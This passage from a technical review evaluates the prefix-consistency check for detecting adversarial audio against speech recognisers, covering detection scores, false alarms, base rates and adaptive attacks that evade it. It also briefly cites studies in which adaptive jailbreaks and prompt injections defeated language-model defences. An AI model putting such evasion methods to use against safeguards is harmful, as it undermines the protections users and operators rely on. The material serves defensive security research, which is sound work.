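| LSTM, Italian | 44.5 | 0.856 | 38.5 | 0.856 |
| LSTM, English | 33.3 | 0.970 | 31.9 | 0.970 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 36.5 | 0.910 | 33.9 | 0.927 |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 31.4 | 0.994 | 30.7 | 0.994 |
| wav2vec, German | 50.9 | 0.984 | 41.5 | 0.984 |
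| Transformer, Mandarin | 49.4 | 0.983 | 32.7 | 0.991 |
| Transformer, English | 53.5 | 0.977 | 37.7 | 0.990 |

Contrary to the literal prediction, the check scored higher on the standard attack without recurrence (0.977 to 0.994) than with it (0.856 to 0.970). A broader version of the explanation is still consistent with these scores, because attention also connects the end of a clip to its beginning, directly instead of frame by frame. The scores don't establish that attention makes attacks easier to detect, because the Italian recogniser got 16% of the words wrong on unaltered speech, against 3% to 9% for the others, so its benign transcriptions may be less stable.

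A purely convolutional recogniser such as Wav2letter+ would be a better test. Each part of its transcription depends on a limited window of audio, so a cut cannot change text beyond the window's reach, however fragile the attack. Both explanations therefore predict that the check will weaken on clips much longer than the window. But the window may be wide. If each of 17 layers covered 15 steps of 20 milliseconds (an illustrative width), the stack would cover 239 steps, or 4.8 seconds. That is longer than the average LibriSpeech test clip, so the effect might only appear in longer recordings.

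Zhang and colleagues attacked Wav2letter+, and the check performed poorly against their clips. They attribute this to the preserved shape of the waveform. But ordinary adversarial clips might also transcribe consistently on a convolutional recogniser, and their comparison doesn't rule this out. At all five cut points, the AUCs they list for the ordinary attack match, to three decimals, those Yang and colleagues had already published for DeepSpeech. Zhang and colleagues also plot higher average error rates for ordinary clips than for their own. This would be evidence against consistent transcription if the ordinary clips had been made for Wav2letter+, but they don't specify the recogniser, so the prediction for convolutional recognisers is still open.

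### Louder perturbations

If perturbations fail because they are so quiet, louder ones should still work more often after the clip is cut, and the AUC should fall. Under the recurrent-state explanation, extra loudness helps only if the attacker uses it to prepare for the changed states.

The table allows a rough test of whether loudness itself protects an attack, since the two attacks in each row share the same recogniser and benign clips. The masked perturbation is louder at its peak in every row, by 0.7 to 16.7 dB, but the AUC never falls by more than 0.001 and rises slightly on the two transformers. This counts against the idea, but it isn't decisive. Averaged over short segments, the noise level differed by less than 3 dB, and the masked attack's higher peaks serve to keep it hidden, not to make the forced text more secure.

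Protopopov's experiments also suggest that loudness is not the main factor in an attack's success. When he made the noise harder to hear, exact successes rose from none to four in ten playbacks, although he had expected the attack to weaken. The quieter version took 11.5 hours to optimise instead of one, across more than 700 simulated rooms, so the longer fitting to varied conditions may have mattered more than the volume.

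Some results link robustness to louder noise. Carlini and Wagner needed a perturbation about 10 dB louder to make a clip withstand faint random noise. Among the Lingvo clips that Dörr and colleagues tested, those with more audible noise were more robust to time shifts, but their makers had also put more weight on simulated room echoes. Liu and Ditzler report an average of −30 dB for their evasive clips and −45 dB for the standard attack, and they attribute the difference to evasion. But Carlini and Wagner's own average was −31 dB, with −45 dB at the quiet end of their range, so the extra noise needed for evasion may be much less than 15 dB.

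All this fits a narrower form of the fragility explanation, in which the forced text holds under the conditions the attacker optimised for but breaks under others. Extra loudness can help an attacker cover more conditions, but it doesn't protect the forced text in general.

A direct test would keep the recogniser, recordings and target phrases fixed and vary only how securely the attack forces the text. Carlini and Wagner's two loss functions could provide this variation, because the refined loss stops strengthening a letter once it outscores the alternatives. If thin margins cause the inconsistent transcriptions, clips made with the refined loss should fail the prefix check more often than clips made with the CTC loss. The test would have to use greedy decoding, because the refined clips often miss the exact target under beam search. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

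## Which attacks the check catches and which it misses

Yang and colleagues first tested the prefix check on attacks that took no account of it. They chose 50 recordings at random from LibriSpeech and 50 from Mozilla's Common Voice, with an average length of about four seconds, and ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on them with DeepSpeech as the target. The perturbations were about 36 dB below the speech. For comparison, they also trained a small neural network to classify clips as benign or adversarial. With the cut at k = 1/2, the AUCs were:

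| Collection | Check, WER | Check, CER | Check, LCP ratio | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.859 | 0.712 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.645 |

Each collection has only 50 benign and 50 adversarial clips, so the margin of error is about ±0.05 by the usual approximation. That is too wide to tell from the table whether WER or CER is the better distance. The check's lead over the classifier is too large to be chance, but the classifier was a weak baseline. It had a single recurrent layer with 64 units and was trained only on the clips Yang and colleagues had collected.

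Against the unmodified Carlini and Wagner attack, their highest AUC is 0.969, for CER at k = 4/5, apparently on the LibriSpeech clips. This is the best of 15 combinations of distance and cut point, all scored on the same recordings, so new recordings would probably give a slightly lower figure. The good results aren't limited to DeepSpeech. Pizarro and colleagues got AUCs of 0.97 or more against the same attack on five of their seven recognisers.

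### Commands hidden in songs

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid voice commands in songs to attack Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Kaldi's acoustic model estimates the speech sound in each frame, and its language model helps turn those sounds into words. They ran a spoken version of the command through Kaldi and worked out which part of the acoustic model's output was enough to produce the right text. They then adjusted the song by gradient descent until the acoustic model's output for the song also contained that part.

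They made more than 200 such songs. Kaldi output the command every time it received the file directly, and 96% of the time when a loudspeaker played a version optimised to withstand noise. None of the more than 200 people in a listening study identified the commands.

Yang and colleagues didn't have the attack's code, so they tested the check on attack songs that Yuan and colleagues had supplied. With k = 1/2, it flagged every one. Yang and colleagues report no result for unaltered songs, so the test doesn't show whether the check detects the attack or simply flags all music. Kaldi's transcription of singing over instruments may well change when a song is cut, even if nobody has tampered with it.

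They don't specify how many songs they used for this test, but another test in the same paper used 25. If these were the same 25, a check that misses one song in nine would still have had about a 5% chance of catching them all. In the other test, they rounded every number in the recording to the nearest multiple of 256 and compared the transcriptions before and after. This also flagged all 25 songs, so they were probably easy to detect with any method that disturbs the sound a little.

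Repeating the command might make such songs harder to catch. Yuan and colleagues suggested repetition only to make the attack more reliable. They point out that a command can last as little as two seconds, so an attacker can put several copies in one song and needs only one to work. If the first half contains a complete copy that doesn't depend on later sound, both transcriptions should start with the same command.

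Yang and colleagues also studied an attack that made a classifier mislabel one-second recordings of single words in 84% of attempts. They didn't run the prefix check on these clips because the temporal dependency in such a short recording "is not obvious". A more basic obstacle is that the classifier always returns one of ten words, so half a recording of "stop" gives a complete word instead of the beginning of a longer text. A recogniser that outputs letters could return a partial word, but the check would have only a few letters to compare.

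### Wrong but consistent

Some attackers want to prevent a correct transcription rather than insert a command. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Hadi Abdullah and colleagues look for a way for a dissident to make a phone call that the other person understands but a government's speech recogniser transcribes wrongly. The title comes from a transcription of "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

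Abdullah and colleagues' attack uses a Fourier transform to split the recording into pure tones, deletes the weakest ones, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. If the recogniser still transcribes the words correctly, the attack deletes more tones. If the transcription is wrong, the attack restores some tones to keep the sound as clear as possible. This search takes at most 15 queries to the recogniser and does not aim for a target phrase. In a study with 61 listeners, the researchers judged only 11% of the listeners' transcriptions incorrect, mostly because sentences were missing from the beginning.

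A test of the prefix check used 266 altered and 534 unaltered recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences. Google's recogniser transcribed each whole recording and its first half, and the two transcripts were compared by word error rate (WER). The check separated altered from unaltered recordings with an AUC of 0.527, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

That figure excludes a fifth of the altered clips, for which Google's recogniser returned empty text for both the whole recording and its first half. Abdullah and colleagues treated two empty texts as identical, with a WER of 0, and dropped these clips to avoid biasing the result. Keeping them would have lowered the AUC to between 0.42 and 0.52, depending on how many benign clips also had a WER of 0.

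The experiment changed both the recogniser and the attack. It didn't test an ordinary targeted attack on Google's recogniser, so some of the fall from 0.936 could be due to unstable transcriptions of benign speech. But the check would probably miss this attack anyway, because deleting weak tones damages the first half of the recording whether or not the second half follows. The recogniser is therefore likely to make the same mistakes in both transcriptions.

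The prefix check measures only whether two transcriptions are consistent with each other. It doesn't compare either one with what the person actually said, so it can miss an attack that makes both wrong in the same way.

| | Text survives the cut | Text changes after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | Most benign clips, which pass | Some benign clips cut in the middle of a word, which cause false alarms |
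| Wrong text | Ordinary recognition errors and many Kenansville clips, which pass | Most Carlini and Wagner clips, which the check catches |

The 2018 results also suggest that transcription errors alone don't trigger the check. Without a language model, DeepSpeech got 37.7% of the words wrong on unaltered Common Voice clips and 12.4% on LibriSpeech clips, yet the check separated benign from adversarial clips about equally well in both collections. This helps defenders, because a detector that flagged every recognition error would be unusable with accented or noisy speech. But an attacker who causes ordinary recognition errors can also pass the check.

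### Targeted attacks that pass and untargeted ones that don't

These results might suggest that the check catches targeted attacks and misses untargeted ones, but there are exceptions in both directions.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made commercial speech recognisers transcribe commands such as "open the door" without first sending them any trial clips (*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). The perturbation started as a recording of the command with the volume turned down. They then adjusted it using a varied set of open-source recognisers, hoping that a clip that fooled all of these would also fool an unfamiliar one.

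All ten attack commands tested on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI succeeded on every service, whether the prefix check was set to k = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. This is probably because the clip contains a faint version of the actual command, so each word of the forced text depends mainly on the sound at that moment, as in ordinary speech. Optimising the clip for many recognisers should also make it less likely to rely on how one particular network links distant sounds.

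However, Fang and colleagues give neither the threshold they used nor the share of benign clips it would flag. With a high enough threshold, any attack would pass. The result at k = 0.2 is especially weak evidence, because a fifth of a recording with a three-word command may produce no text. The experiment shows that some targeted clips can pass some version of the check, but it doesn't show how well a properly calibrated check would work.

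The evidence about untargeted attacks is better. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, a program that protects phone calls from automatic transcription. One neural network encodes the speech as a compact set of numbers, the program adds a prepared perturbation to them, and a second network turns the result back into sound. The same perturbation works on any recording, so the program can run during a call, with a delay of about 0.4 seconds.

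Jin and colleagues trained the perturbation to make one recogniser output a target phrase. But they count a clip as protected if its character error rate (CER) against the true words is at least 50%, whatever the wrong text is. By this measure, AudioShield protected 78% to 91% of clips on four commercial services.

Here the attacker is protecting the speaker's privacy. An eavesdropper could use the prefix check to find out which calls are protected, but not to recover the words. The table gives the check's AUC for AudioShield at three strengths and for three earlier methods that also add the same perturbation to every recording.

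| Method | k = 0.25 | k = 0.50 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier methods | 0.51 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| AudioShield, standard strength (0.5) | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| AudioShield, reduced strength (0.4) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| AudioShield, reduced strength (0.3) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Jin and colleagues first say that a lower AUC means more accurate detection, but then cite AudioShield's low AUCs as evidence that it resists detection. Only the second reading fits the normal meaning of AUC, in which 0.5 is chance.

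On that reading, the check is useless against every method at k = 0.25. The main test clips lasted one to five seconds, so if this test used similar ones, the partial clip was at most 1.25 seconds long and would often contain only a word or two. The check does much better at k = 0.75, where it scores 0.88 against AudioShield at standard strength. That is almost the same as its score against two of the three earlier methods, so AudioShield's claimed advantage there is negligible.

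The weaker settings are harder to detect, but Jin and colleagues found that they also protected a smaller share of clips against Google's recogniser. Some clips made at these settings may therefore have been transcribed correctly, and these would pass the check because the attack had failed. The paper doesn't specify whether the detection test included such clips, or which recogniser the test used.

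One of the earlier methods had no target phrase even in training, and the check still scored 0.88 against it at k = 0.75, so the lack of a target phrase can't fully explain why Kenansville clips pass. The attacks may also differ in how strongly the altered sound favours one transcription. In one AudioShield example, a commercial recogniser transcribed "one season, they might do well" as "most of the time". If the altered sound supports many phrases about equally well, a small change in context could change the output. A Kenansville clip may instead favour the same wrong words fairly consistently.

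### Sounds that silence the recogniser

An attacker can also make the transcript empty by playing a short sound just before the speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) created a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper end its transcription before writing a word. The same sound works for almost any recording, although each version of Whisper needs its own.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, confirmed this on two of the smallest versions of Whisper, using recordings of TED talks. The sound left the transcript empty for 93% of clips on one version and 94% on the other. They also found that the sound still worked with a peak only a quarter as high as the earlier work recommended.

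Neither paper tests the prefix check, but it would probably miss this attack. The sound comes at the start, so it is also in the partial clip. The attacker has optimised it to work before many different recordings, so it should also work before half a recording. Both transcriptions should usually be empty, as they were for a fifth of the Kenansville clips.

When both transcriptions are empty, even the LCP ratio is undefined in the code Yang and colleagues released, so the check has no score to compare with its threshold. A defender could catch silenced clips by adding a separate rule that flags any recording that seems to contain speech but produces no text, though this rule wouldn't test consistency.

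Such a rule would still miss a transcript that starts correctly and stops too soon. Wong and Shen trained a second sound to end the transcription within the first few words instead of immediately. This sound shortened the average transcript by 44% on the larger of the two Whisper versions they tested, even though the training did not fully succeed.

WER and CER can miss attacks that cut the transcription short, because both formulas trim the two texts to the length of the shorter one. Suppose someone says "send the report to anna on friday". If the whole clip is transcribed as "send the" and the partial clip as "send the report", the check compares only the first two words and gives a WER of 0/2. The LCP ratio is 2/3, which is higher than for many benign clips cut in half. To catch the attack, the defender would have to compare the amount of text with the amount of speech, which the prefix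 check doesn't do.

### Late changes and false recordings

The results for the remaining cases can only be inferred from how the check works. Suppose an attacker alters only the sound of "anna" in the same sentence, so that the recogniser writes "emma". If the cut comes before the name, the check compares only the words "send the report to", which are the same in both texts, so the WER is 0/4 and the attack is missed.

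The check can miss an attack that changes only one word. Suppose an attacker alters the sound of a name so that the recogniser writes "emma", and the next words are "on friday". If the partial clip ends just after the name, it includes the altered sound, so the recogniser will probably write "emma" for both clips. The check would catch the change only if the wrong name depended on the sound of "on friday", or if the altered sound also disturbed the words before it. The Carlini and Wagner attack is easier to catch because it can change the whole recording and usually replaces the whole sentence. Changing a single name or number could do just as much harm, for example in a payment instruction.

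What the check catches also depends on the recogniser, because the check relies on later sound affecting earlier text. It would miss even the Carlini and Wagner attack on a recogniser that processes sound only forwards and chooses each letter immediately.

The check would normally miss spliced recordings. If someone cut the word "not" out of "I did not agree", the recogniser would correctly write "I did agree". The recording is false, but the transcription matches what a listener would hear, so this isn't an adversarial clip in the sense used for speech recognition. A rough join might cause an error, but the same error would normally appear in both the whole-clip and partial-clip transcriptions unless the partial clip was cut close to it.

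The check should also miss a computer-generated copy of someone's voice. If the synthetic speech is clear, its first half should transcribe as the first half of the sentence and match the whole-clip transcription. Yang and colleagues didn't design the check to identify the speaker or tell whether the speech was real, and the two transcriptions contain no information about either.

Commands sent by ultrasound should pass the check for a similar reason. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, which exploits a flaw in microphones rather than in the neural network. People near the device hear nothing, but the microphone converts the ultrasound into an ordinary speech signal. The recogniser therefore receives a normal spoken command, and cutting the recording in half should affect it no more than any other speech.

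## False alarms and the limits of use

A benign clip fails the prefix check whenever cutting it short changes its transcript enough, and the score doesn't show whether an attacker or an ordinary recognition problem caused the change. This matters a lot because nearly all the recordings a system receives are benign.

### Why benign clips disagree with themselves

The most obvious cause is a cut that falls inside a word, as when "rats" became "raps".

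Developers of live captions face the same problem. A streaming recogniser transcribes speech while it is still arriving, so its early text always comes from an unfinished recording. Developers call it flicker when later sound changes words already on the screen. *Alignment-Path Distillation from Non-streaming ASR-LLMs for Streaming Speech Recognition* (2026) measures flicker by taking the edit distance between one partial text and the next, then subtracting any growth in length so that new words don't add to the score. It also ignores updates that only complete the last English word and add new ones. The prefix check, by contrast, counts a word error if the partial text ends in "appoint" and the whole text has "appointment".

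A defender could avoid half-words by cutting between words. *WhisperPipe* (2026), a streaming system built on Whisper, uses Whisper's word timestamps to cut its audio at the end of a word. This should also work for the prefix check, but the defender would have to finish transcribing the whole clip before starting on the partial one, so the two transcriptions could no longer run at the same time.

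A measure from flicker research could also fix a flaw in the LCP ratio, which penalises benign clips just for having words after the cut. *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation* (2019) counts the words a system must delete from the end of its earlier text to reach the part both versions share. Dividing that count by the length of the partial text gives 1/6 for the clip about the rats and 0/2 for "and then", with 0 now meaning perfect agreement. But a wrong first word would still give the maximum score.

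A language model can change words much further from the cut. Suppose someone says "recognise speech" and the partial clip ends just after the first word. The recogniser might write "wreck a nice" for the partial clip and "recognise speech" for the whole one, because the second word makes the correct reading more plausible. The WER is then 2/2, although the whole-clip transcription is correct.

In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues tested two English LSTM recognisers, one with a language model and one without. The one with the language model got fewer words wrong on unaltered speech (4.2%, against 5.4%), but the prefix check flagged 7 of its 100 benign clips, against 1 of 100 for the other. This fits the explanation, but the two recognisers also split words into different pieces and had different thresholds.

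Background noise should make the transcriptions of benign clips less stable too, because it leaves more letters with nearly equal scores. Across the seven recognisers in *DistriBlock*, the check's average AUC fell from 0.953 to 0.933 when the benign clips were noisy.

Using a streaming service's own partial text would avoid a second transcription, but it can introduce another source of disagreement. *Partial Rewriting for Multi-Stage ASR* (2023) describes systems that produce partial text with a fast model and the final text with a larger, more accurate one. With such systems, the check would partly measure the difference between the two models.

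Other streaming recognisers never revise their text. *Confucius4-R2T2* (2026) defines a "stable-prefix" recogniser as one whose text at any moment is the exact beginning of all its later text. If a defender took the partial text from such a recogniser, every clip would score 0, apart from any difference caused by an unfinished last word. The check would raise almost no false alarms, but it would also detect almost no attacks.

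### Words that nobody said

Whisper often outputs words when nobody is speaking, which researchers call hallucination. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that the large-v3 version output words for 61.9% of 42 clips of silence or faint room noise, and for 97% of 600 music clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports rates of 63% to 95% for the same version on several collections of non-speech sound. According to Zolkepli, this happens because Whisper's decoder is a language model guided by the audio, so when the audio gives little evidence, it outputs text that was common in its training.

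The transcription also depends on the clip's length. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) cut or repeated 200 non-speech recordings to fixed lengths. Whisper large-v3 produced words for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty seconds. When it did, the words matched those for the original recording in 18% to 31% of cases, depending on the length.

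This could cause a false alarm when someone starts speaking late. Suppose someone presses a button, waits two seconds and says "turn on the lights". DeepSpeech might transcribe the first half as empty text, which would give no score. Whisper might transcribe it as "thank you", the most common hallucination Barański and colleagues found, which would give a WER of 2/2.

The risk of hallucination seems much smaller when the partial clip contains speech. Barański and colleagues added noise before or after 80 spoken clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. One second of noise caused a detectable hallucination in 0.3% of cases, compared with 11.9% for ten seconds and 44.5% for thirty. They counted only repeated text and phrases from a prepared list, so the true rates may be higher.

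These experiments show how Whisper responds to changes in length, but they don't measure the prefix check's false positive rate. That would require cutting clips of ordinary speech and comparing the partial transcripts with the full ones. In *Precision-Varying Prediction*, Pizarro and colleagues ran the check on Whisper and got AUCs of 0.91 to 0.96, but they don't report how many benign clips it would flag at a working threshold.

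A defender can reduce the problem with a voice activity detector, a program that finds the speech in a recording. In another test of speech with added noise, Barański and colleagues used one to remove everything except the detected speech, and the share of clips with hallucinations fell from 21.3% to 0.2%. The defender could then apply k to the remaining speech instead of the whole recording, so the first part would contain speech even if the speaker started late.

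Without such a step, false alarms could affect some people more than others. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study of recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses. In that study, Whisper hallucinated more often for speakers with longer pauses. A threshold set using recordings of fluent audiobook readers could therefore flag these speakers much more often than expected.

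### Short recordings

The WER is coarsest on very short texts. It can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 when there are two words to compare, and 0 or 1 when there is one, so a single damaged word can give the maximum score.

Words at the start of an utterance also tend to be less stable, because they have had less time to settle. *Analyzing the Quality and Stability of a Streaming End-to-End On-Device Speech Recognizer* (2020) predicts whether a word will change partly from how long it has already lasted. In a very short partial clip, every word is close to the cut, with little later sound to confirm it.

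Pizarro and colleagues state in *DistriBlock* that the check needs a minimum length of audio to work best. In *Precision-Varying Prediction*, they add that it "completely failed" on utterances of one or two words, which they had to leave out of the evaluation. Neither paper gives the minimum in seconds.

Liu and Ditzler's lower limit of k = 0.3 is a fraction of the clip, so it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of speech. Their clips lasted 1.73 to 7.8 seconds, and 0.3 of that is 0.5 to 2.3 seconds, or roughly one to six words at a typical speaking pace of 150 words per minute. A minimum number of words would be a more useful rule. At that pace, for the first half of a recording to contain six words, the recording must last nearly five seconds, which is longer than the average clip in the original experiments.

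Many voice commands are shorter than that. "Turn on the kitchen lights" has five words and takes about two seconds, so a cut in the middle leaves two or three words. Moving the cut later keeps more words but makes attacks easier to miss, as with "hello google" at k = 0.9.

The defender must also decide what to do with texts shorter than the minimum length. Accepting them lets an attacker avoid the check by choosing a short target phrase, while flagging them would block ordinary short commands.

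### From AUC to a working threshold

The margin of about ±0.05 on Yang and colleagues' AUC of 0.936 for Common Voice comes from the Hanley and McNeil formula, a standard approximation. For an AUC of A and n clips of each kind, the standard error SE satisfies

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²,

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two adversarial clips both score higher than one benign clip, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one adversarial clip scores higher than two benign ones. With A = 0.936 and n = 50, Q₁ is 0.880, Q₂ is 0.905 and the standard error is 0.026. The 95% interval is therefore about 0.89 to 0.99. This is a calculation from the published figures, not a result that Yang and colleagues report.

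The formula treats all 100 clips as independent, although the adversarial clips may come from the same recordings as the benign ones. It also accounts only for sampling error, not for the effect of a different recogniser or noisier speech. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 would take about 1,250 clips of each kind.

Even an exact AUC wouldn't tell a defender how many attacks the check catches at a low false positive rate. Imagine two detectors with an AUC of exactly 0.936:

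- With detector A, 93.6% of adversarial clips score higher than every benign clip, and the rest score lower than every benign clip. It can catch 93.6% of attacks with no false alarms.
- With detector B, 6.4% of benign clips score higher than every adversarial clip, and the rest score lower than every adversarial clip. It catches nothing until the false positive rate reaches 6.4%.

The prefix check can have a milder form of detector B's problem. Its WER can't exceed 1, and a benign clip with one damaged word before the cut scores 1. If 3% of benign clips score 1, any threshold low enough to flag an attack also flags that 3%, so the only way to get the false positive rate below 3% is to turn the check off.

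In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate below 1% where possible, while still catching at least half of the attacks. The table gives their results on new clips for the standard Carlini and Wagner attack.

| Recogniser | AUC | Attacks caught | Benign clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, English | 0.970 | 65 of 99 | 1 of 100 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 0.910 | 70 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
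| wav2vec, Mandarin | 0.994 | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| wav2vec, German | 0.984 | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 0.983 | 64 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Transformer, English | 0.977 | 96 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

The check has almost the same AUC on the German wav2vec recogniser and the Mandarin transformer, but it caught 96 attacks on one and 64 on the other, where it also flagged more benign clips.

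The zeros in the last column are only limited evidence that false alarms are rare. If the true false positive rate were 3%, a test on 100 benign clips would have about a 5% chance of finding no false alarms. A defender would need to test about 3,000 benign clips with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose the check catches 90% of adversarial clips and flags 10% of benign ones, and one clip in 10,000 is adversarial. These are invented figures, but they are plausible for a detector with an AUC in this range. Out of a million clips:

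- 100 are adversarial, and the check flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are benign, and the check flags 99,990 of them.

Only 90 of the 100,080 alarms are real, or about one in 1,100. Catching every attack would add only ten real alarms, which would barely help. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would help much more, since about one alarm in 112 would be real with detection still at 90%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, far below what a test on 100 clips can measure.

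The same detector is much more useful where attacks are common. If an investigator has 1,000 suspicious recordings and 100 are adversarial, the detector flags 90 of the adversarial recordings and 90 of the 900 benign ones, so half of the alarms are real.

### What to do with an alarm

The simplest response for a voice assistant is to ask the user to repeat or confirm a flagged command. At a 10% false positive rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would get about two extra questions daily, which many people would find annoying. At 1%, they would get one every five days. Repeating the command won't always help, because a noisy kitchen or a habit of pausing can make the two transcriptions disagree again. Confirmation is probably better, particularly if the assistant names the action. A user who hears "Shall I unlock the door?" can say no even if the check flagged the command for the wrong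 reason.

Refusing the command makes sense when acting on it wrongly would be harmful and the user has another way to make the request, such as approving a payment on a screen. It makes much less sense for an emergency call, where ignoring a real request could be worse than acting on a false one. Refusal also gives attackers a new way to stop a device from working, since they could play sounds that make its transcriptions inconsistent.

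A system that doesn't act immediately can log the alarm and let a person compare the recording with the text. This suits call archives and meeting notes, because people can usually still hear the original words in an adversarial clip. But in the example with a million clips, a reviewer would need about 111 hours to listen once to every flagged clip, at four seconds each, and find 90 attacks. The reviewer could start with clips whose text contains a command, a payment or an important name.

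The check is poorly suited to live captions and dictation because its usual version needs the complete recording, so the text is already on the screen before any alarm. A caption system could mark a sentence as doubtful afterwards, but it would also mark one benign sentence in ten, and readers would soon ignore the warning.

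## When the attacker knows the check

Most of the results so far come from attackers who did not account for the prefix check. But Yang and colleagues published the method and its code, so an attacker who expects the check can learn exactly how it works. An attacker who only wants a wrong transcription may not need to, since Abdullah and colleagues' Kenansville clips pass the check even though they were not designed to evade it. An attacker who wants a particular phrase does have to prepare for the check, and the important question is how much louder or less accurate that makes the attack.

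### What a fair test requires

Defences that do well against unprepared attackers often fail against attacks designed to defeat them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image-recognition defences from that year's ICLR conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more, including the prefix check. By then, nearly all designers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak.

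Defences for language models have also failed against attackers who adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give harmful help) and prompt injections (commands hidden in material that a model reads). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise criticises academic tests for often leaving out what a resourceful attacker would do after learning about the defence.

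The standard texts give roughly the same conditions for a fair test. The attacker knows everything about the recogniser and the defence except any random choice the defender makes afresh for each input. For the prefix check, the attacker knows the distance, the threshold and the rule for choosing k, but not the value of k drawn for a particular clip. Once the defence is finished, the attacker builds an attack specifically for it. The attacker can also take as long as necessary because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defence doesn't become more robust by making an attack take ten seconds of computation instead of one.

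The attacker also needs a suitable objective, the quantity the search tries to lower. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a lower value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent objective, even a perfect search can end at a recording that the defence catches, and that failure shows only that the tester chose the wrong objective.

An attack with no limit on loudness should always succeed. The attacker could drown out the original speech with a recording of someone saying the target phrase, which any detector that accepts normal speech would have to accept. If such an attack succeeds less than 100% of the time, the attacker's search has missed a solution that exists. So the useful measure for an unlimited attack is how loud the perturbation had to be, not how often the attack worked.

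One working attack is enough to defeat a defence, whereas a designer's failed attacks prove little unless the designer tried hard.

### Whether the check is hard to attack by gradient descent

Yang and colleagues argue that the check is hard to attack even for someone who knows k, because the process is "non-differentiable". To use gradient descent, an attacker needs to know how a tiny change in the recording affects the objective. The check's score comes from counting word edits, and a tiny change almost never affects the count. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the recording.

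This makes it hard to lower the score directly. Athalye and colleagues found the same kind of problem in many image defences and called it a shattered gradient. They overcame it by using the true computation to find the output and a smooth approximation to find which way to change the input. For example, rounding barely changes a number, so the attacker can ignore the rounding step when calculating the slope.

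An attacker doesn't need a differentiable approximation of the prefix check. An undefended recogniser's final text also changes in jumps, and the standard attack avoids this problem by lowering the loss, which changes smoothly. The attacker can calculate a loss for the partial clip in the same way. Cutting the clip causes no difficulty, because it leaves the kept samples unchanged and drops the rest. The attacker doesn't have to differentiate the edit distance either, because it is zero if the whole clip gives the target phrase and the partial clip gives the start of it.

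Yang and colleagues had the methods to do this. In the same paper, they used Athalye and colleagues' approach to defeat three ways of cleaning up a recording (lowering its sampling rate, rounding its sample values and smoothing it), with success rates of 90% to 100%. Their third attack on the prefix check also calculates gradients through the partial clip, which contradicts the argument that this is hard to do.

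The attacker has to choose carefully how much of the phrase the partial clip should produce, because half of the clip may not contain half of the words. Asking for exactly half of the phrase makes the attack harder than necessary, since the check accepts any amount of text that matches the start of the whole transcription. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the length of the partial phrase.

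### Attacking the clip in pieces

Their first attempt, the segment attack, altered only the part of the clip before the cut. They hoped the recogniser would then transcribe that part the same way whether or not the rest followed. The attack succeeded on one of the 50 clips in each of their two collections.

One of the printed examples shows why. The speaker said "and he leaned against the wall, lost in reverie", and the target was "this is an adversarial example", but the recogniser transcribed the altered clip as "this is an adversarial losin ver". It was still picking up some of the speech after the cut ("lost in reverie"). An attacker who can't alter the second half can change how it is transcribed only through whatever influence the first half has on that transcription.

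The attack came closer to working than the 2% suggests. With a longer target, the same recording was transcribed as "okay google please cancel my medcalosinver" for the whole clip and "okay go please" for the first half. The formula in the released code gives a WER of 1/3. The benign clip about the rats scored 1/6, so a defender with a fairly tolerant threshold would have accepted the adversarial clip, though the end of its command is garbled.

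In the second attempt, the concatenation attack, they altered the two parts separately and joined them. In one version, the first part had to produce the start of the phrase and the second part the rest. In the other, the first part had to produce the whole phrase and the second part nothing. Each part worked alone, but the joined clips failed. In one case the parts gave "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined clip gave "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", which is mostly what the speaker had said.

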